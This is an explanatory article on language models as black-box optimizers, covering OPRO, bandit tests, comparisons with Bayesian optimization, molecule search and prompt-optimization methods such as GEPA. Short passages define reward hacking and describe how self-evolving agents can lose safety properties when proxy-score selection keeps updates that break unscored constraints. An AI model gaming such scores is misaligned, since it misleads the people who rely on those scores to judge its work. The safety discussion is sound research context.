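# Language models as black-box optimizers: improving prompts, code and strategies from scored attempts

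## What does it mean for a language model to optimize from scored attempts?

Black-box optimization means searching for the input with the best score when the only way to learn about an input is to try it and see its score. Engineers do this when they adjust an airfoil's shape in a simulator, and web designers do it when they test which fonts visitors read fastest. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do the searching. The model proposes a candidate, something outside the model scores it, and the model receives the score before proposing another. The candidate can be a list of numbers, a set of written instructions, a computer program, or part of the software through which a model acts. The model itself does not change, so any improvement from one proposal to the next has to come from the text it receives.

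### The problem and the loop

*Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes the service that tunes many of Google's machine-learning systems. It defines the problem by a set X of candidates, an objective function f that assigns each candidate x a number f(x), and a limited budget of evaluations. "Black-box" means that the searcher can learn about f only by trying a candidate x and observing f(x), which uses up part of the budget. The searcher has no gradient, the set of slopes that would show which small change to x raises f fastest. Ordinary neural-network training uses a gradient at every step.

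The crudest method, random search, picks every candidate without regard to earlier scores. Adaptive methods look back. Song, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper that argues for bringing language models into this field, write the adaptive case as a short loop. At step t an algorithm A produces a candidate from a description m of the problem and the history h of earlier candidates and scores:

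x_t = A(m, h_{t−1}), y_t = f(x_t), h_t = h_{t−1} with (x_t, y_t) added at the end.

The standard problem does not include the text description m. A language model can read m, and if m explains that the candidates are instructions for solving school arithmetic, the model starts with a fair idea of what a good instruction looks like. A language model can also work with candidates that are hard for older methods to handle. Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next point, usually needs every candidate as a row of numbers, which is easy for a learning rate but awkward for a paragraph of English. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (Guo and Bereyhi, 2026) adds that the approach is attractive when only a simulation can supply the score, or when the constraints are hard to encode in a standard solver.

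Suppose the candidate is a prompt, the instructions that a model receives with each task. The *proposer* is the model that reads earlier prompts and their results, then writes the next prompt. The *executor* is the model that carries out the tasks under that prompt, and it may be the same model. An *evaluator* (a program, another model or a person) gives the executor's work a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for the goal people care about. Some candidates raise the score without serving the goal, which is called *reward hacking*. The *search set* is the group of tasks that supplies scores while the loop runs. The *held-out set* is a group of tasks that must stay separate from the search set and is used only once, after the loop ends, to check the result. The prompt is part of the *harness*, the prompts, memory, tools and control code around a model that make it an agent. Any of these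 parts can be the candidate instead. A *frozen model* is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed throughout.

### OPRO

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) gave the first clear statement of the method and named it Optimization by PROmpting, or OPRO. Earlier systems had used language models inside evolutionary algorithms to vary existing solutions. OPRO drops the evolutionary algorithm and simply gives the model a list of past attempts and asks for a better one.

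At each step, the proposer reads a *meta-prompt*. When the candidates are instructions for another model, the meta-prompt has three parts. One part contains a few sample tasks with their correct answers and a mark showing where the new instruction will go. Another is the *optimization trajectory*, which lists the earlier instructions with their scores. The last is a short request for an instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

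The trajectory lists past instructions from worst to best. Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse order and a random one, and both gave lower final accuracy and slower progress. They guess that this is because language models tend to produce text resembling whatever is nearest the end of the prompt. They round scores to whole numbers. When they hid the scores and kept only the order, the proposals got worse, so the size of the gaps between scores provides useful information beyond rank. The trajectory holds only the 20 best instructions so far because a model can read a limited amount of text at once. The prompt also includes three sample tasks. In the conference version, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain that they draw new tasks at every step so that the instructions do not fit three particular questions too closely.

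In each step, the program sends the same meta-prompt to the proposer eight times, with the randomness of its output set high enough that the replies differ. The executor answers the whole search set under each new instruction, and the instruction's score is the share of answers that are correct. The program adds the new instructions and their scores to the history, re-sorts it, keeps the best 20 and starts the next step. It stops when the proposer no longer finds anything better or when it reaches a maximum number of steps, by default 200 for prompts. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, the search set was a fixed 3.5% of the 7,473 training problems, or about 260. A full run could therefore try 1,600 instructions and require about 400,000 answers from the executor.

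Yang and colleagues tried batch sizes from 1 to 16 and found that generating eight candidates per step worked best overall. With only one candidate per step, a poor early attempt can mislead the next proposals, but larger batches leave fewer rounds of feedback within a fixed budget. The randomness setting involves a similar tradeoff between refining good attempts and trying different ones. When it was too low, the proposer repeated one instruction for tens of steps, while a setting that was too high tended to make the proposer ignore the history of attempts.

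The same method works for numerical problems. To fit a straight line to data, OPRO lists pairs of slope and intercept with the error of each and prompts the model for a new pair. Yang and colleagues left the error formula out of the meta-prompt because a model that has it can often calculate the answer directly instead of using the scored attempts to search for it.

### Three rounds of an invented example

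Suppose the executor answers questions about dates, the search set has 20 of them, and a program compares each answer with a key. The starting instruction gets 11 right, a score of 55. To keep things short, the proposer writes two candidates per round and the list holds at most four entries. In round one it reads this:

```
Here are some instructions and their scores out of 100, worst first.

instruction: Answer the question.
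score: 55

A sample task: A library lends a book on 20 January for 21 days.
When is it due? Correct answer: 10 February.

Write a new instruction, unlike those above, that will score higher.
```

It writes "Give only the date", which gets 9 right, and "Work through the question step by step", which gets 13. In round two the opening and closing lines stay the same, with perhaps a different sample task, and the list has grown:

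```
instruction: Give only the date.
score: 45

instruction: Answer the question.
score: 55

instruction: Work through the question step by step.
score: 65
```

No line explains why the first entry did badly. But the three together suggest that room for working helps, and the sample task suggests what the working should be about. The proposer writes "Work step by step and check your answer" (14 right) and "Count the days one month at a time, then give the date" (16 right). The weakest entry now drops off, and in round three the list reads:

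```
instruction: Answer the question.
score: 55

instruction: Work through the question step by step.
score: 65

instruction: Work step by step and check your answer.
score: 70

instruction: Count the days one month at a time, then give the date.
score: 80
```

The next two candidates are "List the length of every month first" (12 right) and "Count the days one month at a time, then check by counting back" (17 right). The second combines features of the two best entries. If the budget was seven instructions, or 140 answers, the loop ends here and returns that second candidate with a score of 85.

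That 85 may be partly luck. Each of the 20 questions is worth five points, so the winner leads the runner-up by one answer. An instruction with a long-run accuracy of 80% will score 70 or lower, or 90 or higher, on about two in five sets of 20 questions. A loop that keeps whatever scores best will therefore tend to keep instructions that got lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite only if it beat the current one. The final score overstated accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the search set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. A loop's own scores are therefore weak evidence of how good the result is, and the smaller the search set, the weaker the evidence.

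Hu and Tang's loops also differ from OPRO in using *parent inheritance*, where each new candidate is an edit of the best one so far. OPRO's proposer instead writes each candidate afresh from the whole list. The history can also hold more than scores. In Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, a language model adjusts ten parameters of a simulation of anal cancer. Each round it reads every earlier guess, the simulated incidence, the error for each age group and the clinical meaning of each parameter. They call the problem grey-box because the model has this extra information, but the cycle of guess, simulation and record is the same, and it ends when the budget of iterations runs out.

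### What the loop is not

Training, independent sampling and ordinary in-context learning all resemble the loop.

Reinforcement learning is the form of training most similar to optimizing from scored attempts, since both use rewards to produce better attempts. The difference is that training changes the model's weights. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) writes standard reinforcement learning as an update of the weights from θ_t to θ_{t+1} after each round of experience. In the paper's own experiments, the weights θ stay fixed while earlier responses and their rewards accumulate in the context. Anyone who can send text to a model can therefore run such a loop without access to its weights. The improvement is also stored as text, which people can read, copy to another system or delete.

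Independent sampling, also called best-of-n, draws many candidates from the task description alone and keeps the one that scores best. It is random search with a language model as the sampler, and it can be a strong method because the model's first guesses are already sensible. OPRO also samples independently within each step. It generates eight candidates from the same meta-prompt, so none of them benefits from the scores of the other seven, and feedback passes only from one step to the next. The best score so far can never fall as attempts accumulate, whether or not the prompt includes earlier attempts and their scores, so a rising curve of best scores does not show that feedback helped. Testing that requires a comparison with independent sampling given the same number of draws.

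In ordinary in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt that include the correct answers, so it has nothing to search for. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could learn without those answers. A model had to sort bank customers' queries into 77 categories and learned after each guess only whether it was right. From its own guesses and their outcomes, one Qwen model with seven billion parameters improved from 6.2% to 72.2% accuracy. The tested models gained almost nothing when the rewards were removed or inverted, so having queries in the prompt cannot by itself explain the improvement.

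Where OPRO falls on this line is debatable. Song, Moeini and colleagues place it nearer to learning from examples, because it shows the proposer only its most successful attempts, whereas their own method also shows the failures. This view has some merit, though Monea and colleagues also got their best results by keeping only the correct guesses in the prompt. OPRO is still a search, because the proposer had to produce each example, and an evaluator had to score it, before it could be listed.

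A frozen model can use a history of scored attempts because its output depends on its prompt as well as its weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a basic building block of these models, processing a prompt with context is mathematically equivalent to processing it without the context but with slightly altered weights. The alteration exists only during that computation. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to more realistic blocks, with experiments so far on simple regression tasks.

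### Why it matters that the weights stay fixed

People who test an AI system are testing a model together with its harness, meaning its current prompts, memory and tools. If a loop later rewrites the prompts or tools, the system changes even though the weights stay the same. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which describes an automatic method for searching over harnesses, cites a sixfold performance gap on the same benchmark from changing the harness around a fixed model. Under a rule that requires new tests only after new training, a change of that size would go untested.

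An agent's safety can change as its skill improves. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes experiments that keep the model fixed and compare how often attacks succeed before and after the agent stores and reuses experience from earlier tasks. In one setting, the agent practises only on harmless household tasks and is then tested on harmful instructions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term *state-transition safety* for the general requirement that safety properties survive both the selection of an update and the later steps that store and transform it. Selection by a proxy score can fail to meet this requirement even when usefulness and safety don't conflict. If the score leaves out a constraint, the loop can keep an update that breaks it, and the violation won't be visible in the rising scores.

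## How well do models optimize when they see little more than a list of scores?

A model improving a prompt or a program can read each candidate and judge whether it makes sense, but it can't do this with a point such as (0.51, 0.88). Tests on bare numbers, or on buttons with unknown payoffs, therefore come closest to showing whether a frozen model can learn from scores alone. They also allow a comparison with algorithms designed for this task.

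### Regret and Bayesian optimization

If testers know the highest value a function f can take, they can measure how far a search fell short of it. Let x* be the best possible point and x_1 to x_N the points that the search tried. The *simple regret* is

r = min_i [ f(x*) − f(x_i) ],

the gap between the best possible score and the best score found. Poor guesses along the way cost nothing, so a search that hits the top once has a regret of zero.

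Bayesian optimization, the standard method when each evaluation is expensive, refits its statistical model of past scores, called a *surrogate*, after every evaluation. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score for any untried point, plus a standard deviation for how uncertain that prediction is. A rule called an *acquisition function* combines the two numbers into one, and the algorithm evaluates the point where the result is highest. A common rule is expected improvement:

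EI(x) = E[ max(0, f(x) − best score so far) ].

Suppose the best score so far is 10. Near the point that produced it, the surrogate predicts 10.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In an unexplored region, it predicts only 9, but with a standard deviation of 3. The expected improvement is about 0.11 at the nearby point and 0.76 at the distant one, so the algorithm tries the distant one. If the score there is poor, the uncertainty around it shrinks and the nearby point becomes more attractive. The rule therefore balances exploring new regions against exploiting good ones. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues explain that the method gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows, because the surrogate becomes almost equally uncertain everywhere.

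A language model has no explicit surrogate of the objective and no stated rule for choosing the next point. Any balance it strikes between exploring new regions and refining good solutions has to come from its training and the reasoning it writes down.

### The first tests

Yang and colleagues first tested OPRO on two textbook problems. One was to fit a straight line to 50 noisy data points generated from a known slope and intercept. Each run started from five random guesses at the pair, with both values between 10 and 20. When the true values were 15 and 14, GPT-4 found the optimum after trying 17 different pairs on average. When they were 36 and −1, far outside the starting region, it needed 116. GPT-4 was also the best of the three tested models at following a trend, such as trying an intercept of 4 after the error fell as the intercept went from 7 to 6 to 5.

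The other task was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. With 10 points, all three models found the best route in all five test problems. With 50 points, GPT-4's routes were 11% longer than the best ones, GPT-3.5's were 133% longer, and Google's text-bison's were 220% longer. A simple rule that builds the route by inserting one point at a time came within 9.8% of the best. The models could use the scores on small problems, but this ability declined quickly as the number of possible answers grew.

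Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) reported a less encouraging result in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* They used the *multi-armed bandit*, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses one of several buttons and sees only that button's payoff. In their main version, one button paid out 60% of the time and the other four 40%. The best button therefore fails on its first press in two games out of five, so a good player has to retry buttons that have done poorly. A greedy player, who always presses the button with the best average so far, may never do so.

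GPT-4 with a basic prompt behaved much like the greedy player. In more than 60% of its runs of 500 presses, it chose the best button only a few times and then never returned to it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and varied the wording, the format of the history and the randomness of the output. The only configuration that explored well used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a history that outside software had condensed into a count and an average for each button. The same set-up with the raw history failed. This suggests that part of GPT-4's difficulty was in tallying the results, and that it could choose sensibly once a program had done that.

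### Bandits and hidden hills in 2026

More recent models explore better in the simplest games, though the names of the options can still mislead them. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) adapted the most successful prompt from the 2024 study and gave each model three options worth 75, 50 and 25 points. In the main comparison the payoffs were fixed, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. They scored each game by the total payoff lost, from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that favors options it has rarely tried, scored 0.15.

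When the options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB1 and Qwen3-32B came within 0.01 of it. OLMo-3.1-32B's loss was higher, between 0.29 and 0.47. Austin and colleagues then named the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". Qwen's loss rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, and OLMo's to between 0.79 and 1.00, so in some settings OLMo chose the worst option every time. Gemini was less affected, with losses of 0.17 to 0.27, but its loss reached 0.56 in a clothing-recommendation task where ordinary knowledge about clothes favored the wrong item. Warning the models that names could mislead usually helped, though by very different amounts.

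The models tested were small or cheap, and each condition had ten runs, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger models. The direction of the effect is still informative. A model's expectations help when they match the scores, but they can also stop it from collecting the scores that would correct them.

Models also commit early when the options have no names. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) hid a function with seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak on the interval from 0 to 10, and let the model query 36 or 48 points. OpenAI's GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, reached on average 85% of the maximum height with 36 queries and 72% with 48. A few lines of code reached 94% and 97%. The code spent four-fifths of its queries on random points spread across the interval and the rest near the best point found. In failed runs that the researchers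 examined, a small Qwen model explored for about six queries and then spent the rest near a low hill.

The test penalizes searchers that settle early, and a function with one hidden peak favors a baseline that spends 80% of its budget exploring. But another result also indicates that the models used their queries poorly. JafariRaviz and colleagues split the 48 queries into independent runs and kept the best point from any of them. With four runs of 12, GPT-5 mini's average rose from 77% to 91%. An ideal searcher would gain nothing from splitting, because it could make the same 48 queries in a single run and use all the earlier results to choose each one. Splitting helps when a longer run adds little to the chance of success. For example, if a run of 48 queries finds the peak 30% of the time and a run of 12 finds it 15% of the time, four runs of 12 find it 1 − 0.85⁴ = 48% of the time.

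Keeping a better-organized record of past attempts helped here too. The researchers periodically replaced the small Qwen model's transcript with a summary that sorted the points and listed the unexplored gaps. With six summaries, its average rose from 33% to 62%. More reasoning helped less reliably. GPT-5 mini did worse at medium effort (58%) than at minimal effort (77%).

### Claude models against a Gaussian process

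*Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff, 2026), by researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech, tests the strongest models in this line of work. They are Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which Anthropic released between February and July 2026. The tasks are five standard test functions with known maxima: Branin (two dimensions), Hartmann-3 (three), Ackley and Rastrigin (five each), and Hartmann-6 (six).

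The prompt described the task only as maximizing an objective over coordinates between 0 and 1. It listed some starting points with their scores, the best score so far and the number of rounds left. Each run had 120 further evaluations, which the model used one at a time, in pairs or in fours, giving it 120, 60 or 30 rounds of feedback. Hu and colleagues repeated every condition with five random seeds and ran Bayesian optimization with expected improvement on the same budget.

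The experiments also varied whether the model could see its earlier reasoning. In the *single-turn* version, each round was a new conversation containing only the list of points and scores. In the *multi-turn* version, the whole search was one conversation, so the model could reread what it had written in earlier rounds. Both versions gave the model the same information about the function.

Test functions like these appear in many textbooks and code libraries, so a model may already know the answers. The researchers therefore ran each function both in its plain form and in disguise. The disguise shuffled the axes and reversed each one with probability 1/2. It then raised each coordinate to a random power between 0.5 and 2, which stretches one end of the axis and squeezes the other. It also multiplied all scores by a random factor between 1/3 and 3 and shifted them by up to 10 points. The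 function keeps all its hills and their relative heights, but the published coordinates and values no longer apply. The best point of Ackley and Rastrigin lies at the exact center, and shuffling or reversing the axes leaves it there. Only the random power hides it, by moving it up to a quarter of the range along each axis.

This table gives the average simple regret on the disguised functions when the model proposed one point at a time. Lower is better.

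| Function | Dimensions | Random search | Gaussian process | Opus 5, single-turn | Opus 5, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 2 | 0.45 | 0.0012 | 0.19 | 0.000001 |
| Hartmann-3 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.0004 | 0.73 | 0.000001 |
| Hartmann-6 | 6 | 1.27 | 0.075 | 0.91 | 0.024 |
| Ackley | 5 | 18.6 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 0.35 |
| Rastrigin | 5 | 39.4 | 20.3 | 23.9 | 8.4 |

With only the list of scores, Opus 5 lost to the Gaussian process on all five functions, and on Hartmann-3 it did worse on average than random search. When it could also see its earlier reasoning, it beat the Gaussian process on all five. How well a current model optimizes from scores thus depends heavily on whether it has access to its earlier reasoning. Hu and colleagues do not isolate the reason, but a model without that access has to work out the shape of the function again in each of the 120 rounds.

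The older models did worse even with the full conversation. Of the five disguised functions, Opus 4.8 beat the Gaussian process only on Hartmann-6, and Sonnet 4.6 only on Branin.

With only five runs, a single failure can dominate the average. On Hartmann-6, Opus 5's average regret of 0.024 has a standard error of the same size, as would happen if four runs reached the optimum and one missed it. Opus 5's advantage shrank as the batches grew. With batches of four, which leave only 30 chances to react to new scores, the Gaussian process was ahead on Hartmann-3, Hartmann-6 and Ackley, while Opus 5 kept its lead on Branin and Rastrigin.

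### Recognizing the function

On the plain versions of Ackley and Rastrigin, Opus 5's regret was zero to within the computer's precision. Ordinary search gets close to a maximum but rarely lands on it exactly. The reasoning traces show that the model got there by naming the function and then using what it knew about it to choose the next point. Across the three models, regret on plain functions tended to drop by several orders of magnitude around the time the model recognized the function. On the disguised functions, regret fell much more slowly, even when the model named the function correctly.

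Sonnet 4.6's results show how misleading a plain test can be. With the full conversation, it too had a regret of exactly zero on plain Ackley, compared with 3.4 for the Gaussian process. On the disguised version, its regret was 4.8, worse than the Gaussian process's 3.5. The Gaussian process scored almost the same on both versions, which suggests that the disguise mainly removed the model's shortcut rather than making the function much harder to search.

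Disguising the functions hurt Opus 5's results only a little on Branin and Hartmann-3, but a lot on the three functions with five or six dimensions. One reason is that it could still partly recognize the simpler functions from their shapes. Branin has three equally high peaks in two dimensions, and 120 points are enough to reveal them. The same number of points reveals far less in higher dimensions. A grid with only three values per axis needs 9 points in two dimensions, 243 in five and 729 in six. Rastrigin is especially difficult because it has about 160,000 local peaks in five dimensions, and most small moves from a good point lower the score. A model that cannot recall the answer has to search, and 120 points are few for any search method in five or six dimensions.

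Opus 5's results on the disguised Branin and Hartmann-3 functions may therefore still overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar function of the same size. Its results on the other three functions are better evidence of search, and on two of them, Ackley and Rastrigin, it did much better than the Gaussian process.

### Molecules

Hu and colleagues then tested the same models on meaningful candidates, using a public benchmark of 23 objectives for small molecules. Each objective is a program that scores a molecule between 0 and 1. Some reward similarity to a known drug, some reward a particular chemical formula, and others combine several properties. The models wrote molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text (ethanol is "CCO"). As before, the prompt never named the objective. Each run began with 10 scored molecules from a public library and continued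 with 20 batches of 10, for a total of 210 evaluations, compared with the 10,000 allowed in the original benchmark.

The main measure is the mean score of the ten best molecules found, averaged over all 23 objectives. Opus 5 scored 0.596 with the full conversation and 0.464 without it. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.454 and 0.443 with the full conversation. GenMol, a specialist system trained on a large collection of small molecules, scored 0.590, and ExLLM, which combines a language model with molecular search software, scored 0.738. Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process scored 0.284, about the same as screening molecules from a library (0.282).

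GenMol found good molecules sooner than Opus 5. On a measure that rewards early progress, it averaged 0.500 against 0.422 and was the best of all 34 methods on 13 objectives. ExLLM's lead is striking because it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model than Opus 5. Hu and colleagues point to the extra structure around the model, but their comparison does not separate the effect of that structure from the effect of any extra task information it gives the model.

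Opus 5's scores varied widely around its average. It scored a perfect 1.000 on an objective that rewards rediscovering the drug celecoxib. On one objective based on the drug valsartan, it scored 0.891, while GenMol scored 0.046 and ExLLM 0.014. But on two objectives that reward a specific chemical formula, Opus 5 scored 0.522 and 0.328, while ExLLM scored 1.000 on both. On a general measure of how drug-like a molecule is, Opus 5 scored 0.729, while screening the library gave 0.928.

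### Knowledge and search

Opus 5's lead over the Gaussian process on molecules seems to come mostly from prior knowledge of which molecules are worth trying. A Gaussian process also starts with a prior assumption, that nearby points have similar scores. This works well for smooth functions of a few numbers but helps less with molecules, where 210 evaluations cover a tiny part of the space and most random changes give nothing useful. A model trained on a lot of chemistry text starts with much better guesses.

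The anal-cancer simulation of Gómez-Guillén and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The language model, which knew what each parameter meant, reached a much lower error than a modern form of Bayesian optimization and needed 16 simulations, compared with 110 for the other method. When the researchers added clinical constraints on the parameters, the errors of the two methods became comparable.

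Knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 knew the same chemistry in both versions of the molecule test and still did much better when it could reread its reasoning. The evidence also has a gap, because Hu and colleagues disguised the numerical functions but not the molecules. Several targets are well-known drugs from a benchmark published in 2022, and a model that guesses the drug can go straight to the answer, much as it did with the center of Ackley. Such recall can be useful in drug design, but it would help little with a target that nobody has described.

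*BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026) divides the shortfall of any such search into a *representational gap*, which arises when the model cannot produce a good enough candidate, and a *search gap*, which arises when it could produce one but the search does not find it. The method keeps the language model frozen and trains a small add-on that shifts the model's internal state along a few adjustable directions. Each setting leads the model to write different words or molecules, and Bayesian optimization chooses the settings.

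The combination of a language model and a conventional algorithm was tested on Semantle, a game of finding a hidden word when the only feedback is how close in meaning each guess is. It found more hidden words than strong language-model baselines, and it also scored higher on two of three molecular objectives. A model that proposes good candidates can therefore still benefit from letting a conventional algorithm choose where to search next.

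## How do models improve prompts?

Prompts give a language model more information than coordinates alone do, but scores don't show why one prompt beat another. OPRO gives the model only a list of scored prompts and a few sample tasks. Other methods also show it which tasks a prompt failed, often with an explanation of the mistake.

### OPRO's results

Yang and colleagues reported OPRO's best-known results on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. With no instruction, PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, solved 34.0% of the test problems. With "Let's think step by step", a phrase from earlier research, it solved 71.8%. With OPRO's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", it solved 80.2%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, OPRO's prompts beat human-written ones by up to 50%.

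The winning instructions contain no mathematics and nothing specific to GSM8K. Another proposer's best instruction, "Break this down", scored 79.9%, while a longer variant of the step-by-step phrase from earlier research scored 58.8%. OPRO seems to have found wording that happened to work well for one executor, which it could do from scores alone. Current reasoning models work step by step without being told to, so optimizing instructions this way probably helps much less today.

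### From scores to criticism

A score shows that a prompt is bad but not what went wrong. In the invented example about dates, the model answered 17 of 20 questions correctly with the best instruction. A proposer given only the score of 85 has no information about the three wrong answers. If its input also showed that all three involved February in a leap year, it could add a rule about leap years.

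ProTeGi, which Pryzant and colleagues published in 2023, shortly before OPRO, gives the proposer this kind of information. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure under its earlier name, APO. The program samples questions that the executor got wrong under the current prompt. The proposer writes three possible reasons for the errors, then new prompts that address them. The program scores these prompts, keeps the best four and starts again.

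Researchers call such criticism a "textual gradient" because it suggests a direction in which to change the prompt (Jain and Chowdhary, 2025, *Local Prompt Optimization*). The analogy is loose, since nobody calculates a slope and the suggested change may lower the score. TextGrad, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, extends the analogy to systems that chain several model calls. It passes the criticism backward from the final output to the earlier steps, much as ordinary training passes error signals back through a network.

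Criticism did not always help. Jain and Chowdhary compared ProTeGi with APE, which generates variants of a prompt without criticizing its errors. Both reached 77.7% on GSM8K, but on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic test, ProTeGi scored 96.0% and APE 93.2%. Having ProTeGi's proposer mark a few short phrases and edit only those raised its scores to 79.7% on GSM8K and 97.5% on MultiArith.

### Does the proposer really read the errors?

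Ma and colleagues suspected that the proposer was mostly guessing. They gave five methods the same starting prompts and search procedure, with GPT-4 as the proposer and GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2 as the executor. On many tasks, rephrasing the best prompts without using errors worked about as well as writing criticism. Rephrasing also generally beat OPRO.

They then replaced the real errors with fake ones by flipping the executor's answers across the training examples. The results were comparable on three of four tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, counting objects in a sentence. Fake errors should have ruined the search if the proposer were diagnosing mistakes. On the counting task, GPT-4 kept warning that either executor might not count "a" or "an" as one, sometimes when the prompt already covered the point. From the second step onward, more than half of the proposer's criticisms repeated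 an earlier one of the same prompt.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the proposer relies on its prior assumptions about the task. Those assumptions can still be useful. When the researchers took ProTeGi's prompts after one or two steps and searched for better wordings of the same content, the results beat both ProTeGi and pure rephrasing on most tasks. The criticism had therefore added useful content, but the proposer's first wording often failed to convey it. Poor instruction-following by the executors was partly responsible. When Ma and colleagues inserted simple test instructions, such as including the word "Alright", GPT-3.5 Turbo followed them less than 30% of the time at most steps.

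*Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) similarly found that proposers did better with prompts and scores alone than with written reflection added. Both studies used models that are weak by current standards. They also relied on the proposer to work out the cause of each error, although an evaluator can sometimes report it directly.

### GEPA, step by step

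*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) makes more use of the information available to the evaluator. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves systems that contain one or more prompts, such as a question-answering system with separate prompts for writing search queries, summarizing documents and giving the answer.

The program divides its search set in two. Examples in the *feedback set* supply the failures that the proposer reads, and examples in the *selection set* rank the candidates. For HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the two sets have 150 and 300 examples, and another 300 are held out. One round goes as follows:

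1. The program picks a parent from the pool of candidates, which at first contains only the starting system.
2. It chooses one of the parent's prompts to revise, taking them in turn, and runs the system on a *minibatch* of three random examples from the feedback set. It records the inputs, reasoning and outputs. For each example the evaluator returns a score and, where possible, a written explanation, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that the search missed.
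3. The proposer reads the current prompt, these records and the feedback, and writes a new version.
4. The program runs the new version on the same three examples. If the average score does not rise, it discards the new version.
5. If the score does rise, the program adds the new version to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

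The short reflection prompt in step 3 instructs the proposer to infer a detailed description of the task and to identify "all niche and domain specific factual information" in the responses and feedback. The proposer has to put these facts in the new prompt because the executor may not have them later. The new prompt should also include any strategy that worked and seems general. OPRO's prompt only requests a different instruction with a higher score, whereas GEPA's instructs the proposer to write down what it has learned.

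The acceptance test in step 4 uses only three examples, so it takes little compute but is noisy. An edit that fixes a common error can fail because none of the three contains that error, and a useless edit can pass by luck. Scoring on the full selection set limits the damage from useless edits that pass, but GEPA has no way to recover a good edit it has discarded.

### Choosing parents from a Pareto front

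A simple loop would always revise the prompt with the highest average. Agrawal and colleagues found that this tends to use up the budget on one idea after it has stopped improving. GEPA instead looks at which prompt does best on each separate task. Suppose the pool contains three prompts and the selection set has three tasks, each scored out of 100:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
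|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

One prompt *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is better on tasks 1 and 3 and B is better on task 2. The *Pareto front* is the set of prompts that no other prompt dominates, here A and B. GEPA picks a parent from this set with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each prompt has the top score, so it picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third.

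B has the lowest average, so a rule that kept the two prompts with the best averages would drop it and keep C. But C offers nothing that A lacks, while B contains something that works on task 2. Revising B may keep that strength and remove its weaknesses.

Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which prompt to revise, leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. They used four benchmarks and Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Always revising the prompt with the best average raised the mean score by 6.1 points, keeping the four best prompts raised it by 5.1, and choosing from the Pareto front raised it by 12.4. Choosing from the Pareto front thus accounted for about half of GEPA's gain in this test.

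### The comparison with reinforcement learning

The paper's main claim is that GEPA can beat reinforcement learning while using far fewer *rollouts*. A rollout is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring. The paper compares GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt each task several times and then adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that scored above the group's average. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark. The table gives Qwen3 8B's scores on held-out tasks.

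| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions from several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | Find the articles needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Get help from an outside model without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | Obey exact rules about the output | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
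| LiveBench-Math | Solve mathematics problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

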